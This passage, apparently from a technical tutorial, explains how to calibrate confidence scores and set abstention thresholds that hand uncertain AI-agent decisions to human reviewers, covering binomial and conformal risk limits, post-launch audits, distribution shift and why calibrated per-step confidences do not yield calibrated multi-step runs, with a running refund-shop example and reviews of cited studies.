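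Geifman and El-Yaniv tested their method on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with a target risk of 1% and δ = 0.001. The chosen threshold accepted 78% of the photographs, and 0.79% of those were misclassified. On another 5,000 photographs, coverage was 79% and the risk was 0.92%. The published upper limit for the first set is 0.99%, but the formula gives about 1.5% for roughly 31 errors among 3,900 accepted photographs. A limit of 0.99% would hold with about 88% confidence, not 99.9%. The experiment is good evidence that the risk was close to 1%, but it doesn't show that the risk was almost certainly below 1%.

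*When should we trust the annotation?* applies the same method to molecule identification, with about 8,800 labelled spectra for choosing the threshold. At a risk limit of 50%, the gate could accept up to 87% of spectra if a list of 20 candidates counted as right whenever it included the correct molecule. It could accept few if only the top candidate counted. The model's top candidate was right for 13% of spectra, so even with a perfect confidence score the gate could not have accepted more than 26% at that limit. The error rate on the other half of the data stayed within the limit in every test. However, the 17,556 spectra in the two halves came from only 2,998 molecules, so the number of independent cases may be much smaller than the number of spectra.

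*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact binomial limit to decide which answers a language model should give. With a risk limit of 15% on trivia questions, the average error rate among accepted answers was 12.6% when the method used half of the data to choose the threshold, and 10.2% when it used only a tenth. With fewer labels, the binomial limit is further above the observed error rate, so the method chooses a stricter threshold and accepts fewer answers, but the guarantee still holds.

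### Conformal guarantees

Conformal risk control needs fewer labels because it promises less. It limits the share of all incoming cases that are errors the gate lets through, which is the generalised risk described earlier. With n labelled cases and a target α, the gate uses the lowest threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the next case as if it were an accepted error. The guarantee means that if we repeatedly collected new labelled cases, set the threshold and let the gate handle one new case, the gate would accept an error in at most a fraction α of the repetitions.

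The guarantee holds however bad the agent or its score is, as long as the new case and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as in a shuffled pack of cards. If the shop starts selling furniture after collecting its labels, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the labelled ones, so the guarantee no longer applies.

A target α of 1% takes 99 labelled cases, far fewer than the 1,500 above. But selective risk can be as high as α ÷ coverage, so a gate with that target and 20% coverage may be wrong on 5% of the cases it accepts. To limit selective risk to 1% at that coverage, the operator would have to set α at 0.2%, and the gate would then accept nothing with fewer than 499 labelled cases.

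Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, show how large the difference can be. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems within a fixed number of tokens. Its confidence score depends on how improbable the least expected tenth of the tokens in its final answer were. They set the threshold on 300 labelled problems with a target of 6.5%, which allows 18 accepted errors, since 19 ÷ 301 = 6.3%. These are the results on 300 other problems from the same collection, at the shorter token limit:

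| Share of all problems | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers submitted | 29.3% | 16.7% |
| Wrong answers submitted | 30.3% | 5.8% |
| No answer submitted | 40.3% | 77.5% |

The gate met its target, but about 26% of the answers it submitted were wrong. Chen and Li state this distinction clearly and also tried to certify the error rate among submitted answers, which is much harder. If the operator tests ten thresholds and tolerates a 10% chance of a false certificate, certifying an error rate below 10% takes at least 44 submitted answers, even when none are wrong. With their score, only 3 of 72 attempts on this collection produced a certificate, and all three were for a 30% limit.

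The two kinds of risk are easy to confuse. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and a gate blocks the risky ones for review. They write that with α = 0.01, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful on average. However, their formula divides the number of harmful actions the gate lets through by the number of all proposed actions, including the blocked ones. If the gate lets through half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those could be harmful.

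The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of labelled cases, while an operator has only one. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) calculates how far the true error rate can be from the target with a single set. With 50 labelled cases and a target error rate of 10%, the true rate exceeds 15% for about one set in nine. In Chen and Li's tests, 28 of 36 gates met their target on new problems. An operator who needs assurance about a particular gate should use the binomial limit, which fails for at most 5% of labelled sets.

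### The gap between target and achieved risk

Target calibration error is the average gap between the error rate an operator aims for and the gate's error rate on new cases. Phillips and colleagues used it in March 2026 to test abstention based on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. They tested four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of questions. For each target, they chose the most lenient threshold whose observed error rate met the target, with no safety margin. The table gives the target calibration error averaged over the four models.

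| Confidence score | General trivia | Biomedical questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.189 | 0.278 | 0.553 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings among ten sampled answers) | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.411 |
| Semantic entropy predicted from the model's activations | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.551 |
| Correctness predicted from the model's activations | 0.061 | 0.215 | 0.491 |

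An error of 0.109 means that a gate tuned for a 10% error rate might have a true error rate of about 21%. One cause is that semantic entropy is zero whenever all ten samples agree, even on a wrong answer. If 15% of the answers with zero entropy are wrong, no threshold can bring the risk below 15% without rejecting every answer.

Combining semantic entropy with the correctness predictor usually helped. For one model, it reduced the error on trivia from 0.215 to 0.057. But for another, it raised the error on biomedical questions from 0.197 to 0.389, although AUROC improved slightly, from 0.717 to 0.722. An operator who compared only AUROC would have chosen the combined score, even though it missed its targets by more.

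Phillips and colleagues used 150 of the 1,000 questions in each set to choose thresholds and another 150 to test them. If a gate accepts 30 of the 150 test questions and its true risk is 0.10, chance alone will typically put the observed risk off by about 0.05. Errors of 0.06 to 0.08 could therefore be mostly noise.

The medical results have another explanation. When a gate accepts no answers, target calibration error uses the error rate the model would have if it answered everything. This is why one model got exactly 0.657 with six of the seven scores. A gate that hands over every question the model can't answer reliably is safe, yet it gets one of the worst results on this measure. An operator should read the measure together with coverage.

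### Missing labels after launch

Once a gate is in use, the shop gets labels only for the cases handed to a clerk. It can compare the clerk's decision on each refund request with the one the agent proposed. Nobody checks the requests the agent handles alone, so the shop learns about the agent's errors only below the threshold. Complaints are a poor substitute for labels, because a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may write in, but one who received money by mistake probably won't.

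Using a language model to check the accepted cases is cheap but unreliable. Mouzouni had GPT-4.1 judge answers without showing it the correct ones. It approved 86% of its own wrong answers to multiple-choice knowledge questions, and between 38% and 94% of wrong answers across the models and tasks tested. If 100 of 10,000 accepted decisions were wrong, a judge that approved 86% of the errors would flag only 14.

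A random audit gives an unbiased estimate of the risk. The shop sends a random 2% of the requests above the threshold to a clerk as well. For 10,000 such requests, that is 200 audits, which cost 400 dollars at 2 dollars each. If the true risk is 1%, the audit finds two errors on average, and there is a 13% chance that it finds none. The upper limit on the risk would be 1.5% even if the audit found no errors, and 3.1% if it found two.

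An audit of this size can detect only large changes. Suppose the shop raises an alarm when it finds five or more errors. If the risk is still 1%, this rule gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

| True selective risk | Errors among 10,000 accepted | Expected errors in the audit | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2 | 5% |
| 2% | 200 | 4 | 37% |
| 3% | 300 | 6 | 72% |
| 5% | 500 | 10 | 97% |

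If the risk doubles, the shop will probably miss it, and the 100 extra errors will cost 5,000 dollars. Auditing 10% would cost 2,000 dollars and detect a doubling about 85% of the time, with about the same rate of false alarms. The shop could also combine several months of audits, but the older results would make a recent rise in errors harder to see.

Recomputing the upper limit after every audited case, and stopping as soon as it looks good, creates the same problem as trying many thresholds. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses limits that remain valid however often the operator checks them. On a stream of exam questions with a maximum allowed risk of 30%, the system acted on 90.9% of questions and stayed within that maximum in all 20 repetitions. This was an easy test, because acting on every question would have kept the risk below 29%.

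The clerks' own mistakes matter more as the target gets stricter. If they wrongly mark 1% of correct decisions as errors, even a flawless agent has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 audits without an apparent error. A second clerk should therefore review each apparent error. Clerks can also miss real errors, especially if they see the agent's decision before making their own, so the shop should hide it until then.

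## Does a gate that passes in testing hold when the cases change?

The error limits in the previous section apply only while new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. When the cases in use differ from the test cases, which is called shift, the effect on a gate depends on what has changed.

| What changes | Calibration | Ranking | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs, for example when the shop starts to sell furniture | Usually gets worse, mostly towards overconfidence | Can hold among the new cases and still fail when old and new cases mix | Often lets through a larger share of errors |
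| Only the base rate of success | Changes by an amount the operator can calculate | Stays the same | Selective risk and coverage both change |
| The model or agent behind the score | Can change in either direction | Can change | No longer has a known selective risk |

Inputs can shift without any new type of case. In an earlier example, 600 routine requests (99% right) and 200 unusual ones (93% right) shared a calibrated score of 0.975. If the next month brings 200 routine and 600 unusual requests, the success rate at that score falls to

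(200 × 0.99 + 600 × 0.93) ÷ 800 = 0.945.

A gate at 0.96 still accepts all 800 requests. The errors cost 2,200 dollars, while reviewing every request would cost 1,600 dollars. The agent's accuracy on each type of request is the same as before, so a score that gave the two types 0.99 and 0.93 would have stayed calibrated.

If the shop replaces the model, a confidence of 0.96 may correspond to a different success rate, even if the requests look the same. A policy change can have a similar effect. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, approving a return 45 days after purchase becomes an error.

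### A lower base rate

Suppose the refund agent's score of 0.96 was calibrated when the agent succeeded on 90% of requests. Then the mix of requests moves, and it succeeds on only 60%. Everything else stays equal, meaning that right decisions get the same spread of scores as before, and so do wrong ones. The calculation is easiest in odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

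new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

A score of 0.96 corresponds to odds of 0.96 ÷ 0.04 = 24, and the old base rate of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9. Dividing 24 by 9 gives about 2.7, so right decisions receive this score about 2.7 times as often as wrong ones. The new base rate of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5. The new odds for the score are therefore 24 ÷ 9 × 1.5 = 4, or a probability of 0.80.

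At a true probability of 0.80, acting costs an average of $10 per request, while a review costs $2. The shop would have to raise its threshold to 0.993 to act only when the true probability is at least 0.96. The table shows what can happen if it leaves the threshold unchanged.

| 1,000 requests | 90% base rate | 60% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 540 of 900 | 360 of 600 |
| Wrong decisions accepted | 6 of 100 | 24 of 400 |
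| Coverage | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Selective risk | 1.1% | 6.3% |

AUROC is the same in both columns, but the gate's error rate becomes almost six times as high. Coverage also falls, which might make the gate look more cautious despite the extra errors.

The shop can correct the score if it knows the new base rate. To estimate that rate, it could have a clerk check 100 requests chosen at random from all requests, regardless of score. If the agent is right on 60 of them, the true base rate is probably between 50% and 70%, and a score of 0.96 should be corrected to between 0.73 and 0.86. That is enough to show that the old threshold no longer works, and it takes far fewer labels than certifying the accepted cases directly. But the correction is reliable only if nothing else has changed.

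### Unfamiliar inputs

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran an early large comparison of confidence scores under shift. They applied 16 types of distortion, each at five intensities, to the photographs in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Every method became less accurate and less calibrated as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted photographs, gave a low ECE when there was little or no distortion, but its ECE rose sharply with stronger distortion. In a test on advertising clicks, they replaced a growing share of the input values with random ones, and temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than no recalibration.

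Ensembles held up best on most of the tests, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original under medium or strong distortion, so the extra size of an ensemble doesn't explain its advantage. On handwritten digits, a different method had by far the best Brier score under heavy shift. That method had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images, so an operator who chose from the ordinary test results would have rejected it.

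Shift damages ranking most when familiar and unfamiliar cases arrive together. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD dataset. They tested it on equal numbers of questions from SQuAD and from one of five other datasets, which included news articles and trivia. The model was right on 81% of the SQuAD questions and on 18% to 48% of the others.

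The model's confidence was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not low enough. At a confidence of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere. A shared threshold therefore accepts too many unfamiliar questions and too few familiar ones. Pooling the two sources in a calibration test could hide this. If equal numbers of questions from each had a confidence of 0.6, their combined success rate would be 62.5%, and the score would look almost perfectly calibrated.

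Kamath and colleagues trained a separate predictor of the model's errors, using the passage length, the answer length and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on SQuAD and a second dataset, then tested it on SQuAD and a third dataset not used in training. They repeated this for all 20 combinations of second and third datasets. The table shows how many questions could be accepted using each score, with 80% of the accepted answers right.

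| Confidence score | Average coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's highest probability | 48.2% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and one other dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% |

About 70% of the improvement came from using a trained predictor, and the rest from including some unfamiliar questions in its training. The predictor gained almost nothing over the model's own confidence when all the test questions came from a single source, which supports the explanation that mixing sources makes the confidence ranking unreliable. The predictor helped most when the two extra datasets were similar, as with two collections based on web search results.

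Some of the measured overconfidence came from the answer key, which marked acceptable answers as wrong. For one pair of datasets, Kamath and colleagues read 100 of the predictor's most confident errors and found that 62% were acceptable answers. An operator who tests a gate on new material should check the answer key before concluding that the confidence score is unreliable.

Recent models have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on four sets of satellite and aerial photographs, adding artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. They measured how much accuracy rises when a gate drops the least confident 10% of answers. This gain shrank to zero as severity rose. It became slightly negative for one simple baseline under cloud and for three satellite-trained models under sensor noise, which means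 the dropped answers were right more often than the ones the gate kept.

Lehmann and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a reliable signal for handing cases over under such shifts. But the vanishing gain overstates how badly the signal failed, because the model's accuracy also collapsed. If a model is right on a fraction a of the images, dropping 10% of them can raise accuracy by at most a ÷ 9, even with a perfect confidence score.

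| | No cloud | Cloud at level 3 | Cloud at level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from dropping 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC ÷ that of a random order | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

The second and fourth rows are approximate because they are derived from averages over all models and datasets. They suggest that cloud made the ranking much worse, but still better than random even at level 5. That would not help an operator much, because a gate needs a far better ranking when only 15% of answers are right than when 84% are.

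A model's calibration on clear images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 models by ECE on clear images and again at cloud level 3. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For accuracy rankings, the correlation was 0.39. Temperature scaling fitted on clear images didn't help at level 3, where the satellite-trained models had an average ECE of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108.

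### A new agent behind the score

Operators replace models often, so they need to know whether a score that worked for one agent will work for the next. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests this on 4,989 recorded runs in which ten coding agents attempted the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified. A separate predictor estimates the chances of success and of failure from the part of a run completed so far, so that an evaluator can stop the run early. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents and applied it to the tenth, with both thresholds fixed at 0.95, and repeated this until each agent had been left out once.

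| Forecasts with a score of at least 0.95 | Number | Mean score | Actually right | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all agents | 2,465 | 0.966 | 94.6% | +0.019 |
| Success, GPT-5-mini | 235 | 0.969 | 78.3% | +0.186 |
| Failure, all agents | 357 | 0.961 | 85.4% | +0.106 |
| Failure, all agents except Gemini 3 Pro | 332 | 0.961 | 91.9% | +0.042 |

The forecasts of success look almost calibrated overall, but GPT-5-mini accounts for 51 of the 132 wrong ones and fewer than 10% of the total. A gate that accepted GPT-5-mini's work at this threshold would have let through about one failure in five.

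Cao also applied the odds correction from the base-rate example, using each new agent's actual success rate, which an operator would not know in advance. For GPT-5-mini, the gap fell only from 0.186 to 0.142, so its lower success rate explains about a quarter of the gap. For forecasts of failure, the correction reduced the overall gap from 0.106 to 0.042, but almost entirely because of Gemini 3 Pro. All of that agent's test runs succeeded, so all 25 confident forecasts of failure for it were wrong. Leaving out those 25 forecasts gives the same gap of 0.042 without any correction.

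To see whether such problems were common, Cao held out two agents at a time and scored both with the same predictor. Across the 45 pairs, the two agents' corrected gaps for success typically differed by 0.018. GPT-5-mini remained an exception whichever agent it was paired with, and tightening the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 widened its corrected gap from 0.11 to 0.17. Most changes of agent were therefore harmless in this test, but an operator could not have predicted from the other agents' results which change would cause trouble.

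It is unclear how far this result extends. Cao repeated the test with 29 models on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and found no similar pattern. But at the 0.95 threshold, only one model made at least 20 forecasts of success, and GPT-5-mini made none, so this test can't show whether GPT-5-mini's confident forecasts would have been wrong there too.

### Distance and likelihood ratios

One proposed remedy is to measure how far a new case is from the cases a model already handles well. This distance is usually calculated between the network's internal features, the list of numbers it computes for each input before producing an answer.

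Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive such a score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of case x among the cases that the model gets right, and p_w(x) its density among those it gets wrong. The best possible score is the likelihood ratio

p_c(x) ÷ p_w(x),

or any increasing function of it. Among all gates that hand over the same share of right answers, a gate with a threshold on this ratio lets through the smallest share of wrong ones. The 2.7 in the base-rate example is a ratio of this kind, calculated for a score instead of a whole case. The ratio ranks cases exactly as their true probability of being right does, so the lemma doesn't remove the hard part, which is to estimate it.

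To estimate it, Heng and Soh store the features of labelled cases in two groups, those the model got right and those it got wrong. For a new case, they find the nearest neighbours in each group and compute

score = log(distance to wrong cases) − log(distance to right cases),

averaging the logarithms over 25 to 50 neighbours. They then add a multiple of the margin between the model's two largest logits. The table gives the average AURC for two image classifiers and one text classifier, on test sets that mostly mix ordinary and shifted cases. The shifted images include sketches and distorted photographs.

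| Confidence score | CLIP, images | EVA, images | DistilBERT, product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 0.084 | 0.054 | 0.139 |
| Distance to all known cases | 0.098 | 0.056 | 0.213 |
| Margin | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.141 |
| Difference of log distances | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.142 |
| Difference of log distances plus margin | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.138 |

The combined score is the best in every column. But on images, the margin alone, which uses no distances, provides 80% to 90% of the improvement over the highest probability. On product reviews, no score improves much on the highest probability. Plain distance to known cases is the worst score in all three columns, probably because it measures how unusual a case is, and a model can be right on unusual cases and wrong on ordinary ones.

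The difference of log distances has a weakness that these averages don't show. It depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so a high score is no evidence that a case resembles earlier ones. A case at distance 2 from the right cases and 4 from the wrong ones scores ln 2 = 0.69, and so does a case at distances 200 and 400, which is unlike any the model has been given.

Adding a distance can also make a gate worse on ordinary cases. On undistorted CIFAR-10 photographs, *ShiftGuard* combined two confidence measures with the distance to the average features of the predicted class. The distance lowered AUROC from 0.924 to 0.881. With 1,000 labelled images and a risk limit of 5%, a gate could accept 84.8% of the test images using the best confidence score, but 80.6% using the combination with distance. With only 250, no threshold could be certified for that combination. The experiment used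 one network and did not test shifted images, so it does not show whether a simple distance helps on unfamiliar cases.

### A fallback for unfamiliar cases

An operator can have a person take over any case that lies too far from the known data, whatever its confidence score. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested such a rule on a model that uses weather and river flow to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. They set the penalty at 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review. If a day's measurements lie further from the training data than those of 95% of the training days, the rule sets the estimated risk of error to at least 50%, which always triggers a review at these penalties.

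They then applied the model, without adjustment, to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. Chow's rule, which used the model's own confidence, sent only 8% to 36% of days to review. The distance rule sent every day at every station to review, so its loss was exactly 1 unit a day when the reviewer was always right. This was the lowest loss of any policy at eight of the ten stations.

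This is a success for safety, but the rule no longer distinguished between cases. Setting the cut-off to flag anywhere from 1% to 20% of the training days made no difference at the new stations. When Yu and colleagues instead required every policy to send exactly half of the days to a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, their learned risk score cost 1.773 units a day and Chow's rule 1.778. The low cost of the fallback also depends on the reviewer, because at 95% accuracy the guaranteed limit on the cost of a flagged day rises from 1 unit to 6 (1 + 0.05 × 100).

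For the refund shop, a distance rule would probably catch the first furniture requests. It would not catch requests affected by the shorter return period, because they look the same as before. Yu and colleagues state that their own rule has this limit. An operator can cover known changes more simply, by handing all affected cases to a person whenever a policy, product range or model changes.

### Testing with a frozen threshold

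AURC and coverage at a given accuracy measure ranking on the shifted cases. Both are calculated as if the operator could choose the threshold afterwards, using labels from the new source. For example, Kamath and colleagues' coverage of 56.1% comes from the best threshold for each mixed test set. A gate in use has a fixed threshold, so the shop should set one on ordinary requests, then record selective risk and coverage separately for each condition. The numbers in the shop example are invented.

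| Condition (1,000 requests each) | Accepted | Errors accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Slightly blurred receipts | 560 | 8 | 56% | 1.4% |
| Badly blurred receipts | 520 | 39 | 52% | 7.5% |
| Furniture | 320 | 32 | 32% | 10.0% |
| All conditions | 2,000 | 85 | 50% | 4.3% |

The overall risk of 4.3% depends on the arbitrary choice to test equal numbers from each condition. The 10% risk in the worst condition is a better guide to what could go wrong. On badly blurred receipts, coverage falls by only 8 points while selective risk rises more than sevenfold, so the shop could not rely on coverage alone to detect the problem.

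Raising severity in steps shows where the gate starts to fail. A test with only slightly blurred receipts would have made the gate look robust, much as mild distortion made temperature scaling look adequate in Ovadia and colleagues' experiments. For an agent, the steps could be the share of database lookups that fail or the number of missing documents. Artificial damage only approximates real damage, and Lehmann and colleagues point out that the same severity level can mean different physical conditions in different datasets.

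The shop should also hold out whole domains, such as a product category, a country or an agent. If it splits furniture requests at random between tuning and testing, the test won't show how the gate would have handled furniture before the shop had labelled any. The held-out domain has to stay out of every stage before testing, including training, recalibration and the choice of threshold. Cao excluded the new agent even when determining which words the predictor could use. Holding out only one of two very similar domains makes the test too easy, since Kamath and colleagues found that experience with one dataset helped most on similar ones.

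The worst result among many small tests can be bad by chance. Suppose a gate has a true risk of 2% in each of ten conditions, and the shop checks 100 accepted cases in each. There is a 41% chance that at least one condition shows a measured risk of 5% or more, so the shop should repeat the worst test on new cases before it changes the gate. The upper limits from the previous section apply to each condition separately, so showing that risk is below 1% in every condition takes at least 299 error-free accepted cases in each.

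### Why no test covers every shift

A test can only rule out failures on the kinds of cases it contains. Suppose the shop has never labelled a furniture request. The agent might handle furniture perfectly or get every such request wrong, and the test results would be the same either way, however many other requests the shop labels. If the agent does get them all wrong, it will fail on any furniture request the gate lets through, so the only gate that is safe in either case sends them all to a person.

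Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) argue in *Learning When to Stop* that a system that learns a series of actions by imitating an expert has to be able to stop, because a new environment may contain situations that never occur in the training data. Even unlimited demonstrations from the old environment can't determine what the expert would do in those situations.

They also prove a result for a learner that has some information about the new environment. The learner gets demonstrations from the old environment and recordings from the new one that show which situations the expert met but not what the expert did. Their algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with all the demonstrations and picks one to follow. It uses the recordings to select a small group of the others as checks, and it stops at the first situation where any of them would act differently from the chosen one. With enough data, the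 system rarely stops in the old environment, and in the new one it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

The basic guarantee requires that the expert's policy be among those the learner considers and that the expert would act the same way in both environments. A change in refund rules would break the second condition, although Goel and colleagues extend the result, with weaker guarantees, to experts who differ somewhat. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the system will finish much of its work in the new environment. If the situations differ enough, it may stop almost immediately, as the river model's fallback did when it sent every day to review.

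One benefit of handing over every unfamiliar case is that the clerks' decisions label all of them. If the existing threshold would accept 60% of the furniture requests, about 500 requests would supply the 299 accepted cases needed to show a risk below 1%, provided none of those cases is an error. At 2 dollars per review, that costs about 1,000 dollars.

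## Why do calibrated steps not make a calibrated run?

The refund agent can attach a confidence score to each step, such as looking up the order, but the shop needs to know how likely the whole run is to succeed. The simplest estimate is the product of the step confidences, but it can be far too high or too low even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated.

### Step-level and run-level calibration

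Let Yₜ equal 1 when step t is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let cₜ be the agent's stated probability that the step is right. Step confidence is calibrated if

P(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p, for every value p that cₜ takes.

Let Y equal 1 when the whole run succeeds, and let rₜ be the stated probability, after step t, that it will. Run-level confidence is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | rₜ = p) = p, for every value p that rₜ takes, at each step t separately.

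Lin and colleagues give both definitions. They require calibration at each step separately because overconfidence late in a run could otherwise cancel out underconfidence early on. The condition at step t covers only runs that reach step t, so the mix of runs changes as the shorter ones finish.

### Links between steps

Suppose a run has two steps and succeeds if both are right. Lin and colleagues let a single fair coin decide both steps, in one of two ways.

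| | Step confidences | Product | Runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps are right on heads | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| Step 1 is right on heads, step 2 on tails | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0% |

Each step is right half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated in both cases. The product is wrong because it ignores how the steps are linked. If p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, then

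P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The coin examples have correlations of ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. If two refund steps are each right 90% of the time, the product is 0.81, but a correlation of 0.5 raises the true probability that both are right to 0.855. For two such steps, that probability must lie between 0.80 and 0.90.

With longer runs, the share of runs without an error can vary much more for the same step accuracy. If 100 runs have ten steps each and 90% of all steps are right, there are 100 wrong steps. Every run has an error if those wrong steps are spread evenly, but 90 runs have none if the wrong steps all fall in the other ten. If the errors are independent, about 35 runs have none.

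Correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine how often every step in a run is right, either. Suppose three steps are each right half the time, and steps 1 and 2 are independent. If step 3 is right exactly when the first two have the same outcome, all three steps are right in a quarter of runs, but if it is right exactly when they differ, all three are never right in the same run. Every pair of steps is uncorrelated in both cases.

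### The exact chain rule

When a run succeeds only if every step is right, one product is always exact:

P(Y = 1) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T,

where T is the number of steps and qₜ is the probability that step t is right given that all earlier steps were right. In the coin examples, q₁ is 0.5 and q₂ is either 1 or 0, which gives the correct answers of 0.5 and 0.

Step confidence doesn't have to equal qₜ to be calibrated. Suppose half of all refund requests are simple, with each step right 99% of the time, and half are complicated, with each step right 81% of the time. Each run has ten steps, which are independent within each kind of request. One agent states 0.99 at each step of a simple request and 0.81 at each step of a complicated one. Multiplying its step confidences gives 0.90 for simple runs and 0.12 for complicated ones, which are the correct probabilities of success. Another agent states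 0.90 at every step, which is equally well calibrated, but its product is 0.35 for every run, while 51% of runs succeed.

Estimating qₜ from past runs takes a lot of data, because only runs with no error before step t can be used. If each qₜ is 0.90, only about 122 of 1,000 labelled runs are free of errors after 20 steps, and about 15 after 40.

Lin and colleagues also derive how far qₖ differs from the overall success rate pₖ of step k:

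qₖ − pₖ = ρₖ × √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)) × √((1 − Rₖ₋₁) ÷ Rₖ₋₁).

Rₖ₋₁ is the share of runs with no error before step k. The prefix coupling ρₖ is the correlation between step k being right and all earlier steps being right. With pₖ = 0.90 and ρₖ = 0.1, qₖ is 0.91 if 90% of runs have no earlier error, but 0.98 if only 12% of runs have none. Even a weak coupling can therefore have a large effect on qₖ late in a run.

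### Overconfidence and dependence

Small errors in step confidence compound. If ten independent steps each have a stated confidence of 0.95 but are right 90% of the time, the product of the confidences is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, while the run's true success rate is 0.90¹⁰ = 0.35. A gap of 5 points at each step becomes 25 points for the run. After 20 steps, the figures are 0.36 and 0.12, so the product is about three times the true rate.

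A strict gate is even more sensitive to small errors in per-step confidence. For a run of ten independent steps to succeed 96% of the time, each step must be right about 99.6% of the time. If the agent's stated confidence is 0.996 per step but it is right on 99% of steps, only about 90% of its runs succeed. At the refund shop's original costs, acting without review then costs an average of about $4.80 per run, while a review costs $2.

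When step errors are positively dependent, they cluster in the same runs, so more runs have no errors than if the errors were independent. Multiplying the true step accuracies therefore underestimates the share of runs that have no errors.

There is good reason to expect such clustering. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Hard tasks could produce this pattern even if one error never caused another. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tests more directly whether errors cause later errors. Planting wrong answers in a model's history lowered its later accuracy, and hiding older turns let it continue for longer before failing. Prompting the model to check its own work did not fully remove the effect.

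### Chains of four questions

Lin and colleagues measured both effects using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight language model released in 2024. They grouped questions into chains of four and counted a chain as a success only if all four answers were right. The model answered either school maths problems from GSM8K or trivia questions from TriviaQA, with the four questions either in one shared context or in separate ones. Each condition had 150 chains.

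| Condition | Steps right | Step ECE | Chains right | ECE of the product | Correlation of step errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, shared context | 78.2% | 0.175 | 42.0% | 0.420 | 0.089 |
| Maths, separate contexts | 79.2% | 0.184 | 38.0% | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| Trivia, shared context | 74.0% | 0.159 | 29.3% | 0.361 | 0.001 |
| Trivia, separate contexts | 73.0% | 0.203 | 28.7% | 0.466 | 0.019 |

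Multiplying the confidences raised ECE from 0.16–0.20 for steps to 0.36–0.53 for chains. Only maths in a shared context had a measurable correlation between errors. There the average product of stated confidences was 0.840, the product of true step accuracies was 0.372, and 0.420 of the chains succeeded. The overestimate therefore splits into

0.840 − 0.420 = (0.840 − 0.372) − (0.420 − 0.372) = 0.468 − 0.048.

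Overconfidence added 0.468 to the estimate's error, and dependence offset 0.048 of it. In the other three conditions, the product of true accuracies was within about 0.01 of the actual success rate. Almost all of the error thus came from the confidence scores rather than the assumption of independence.

Lin and colleagues also trained a simple model to predict chain success from summaries of the four confidences, such as their mean and minimum. Its ECE was between 0.04 and 0.18. They infer that the product's main fault is poor step calibration, since their model does not represent dependence between steps. The split above is better evidence than this argument, which is weak because a model trained on the outcomes of whole chains can correct for the average effect of dependence without representing it.

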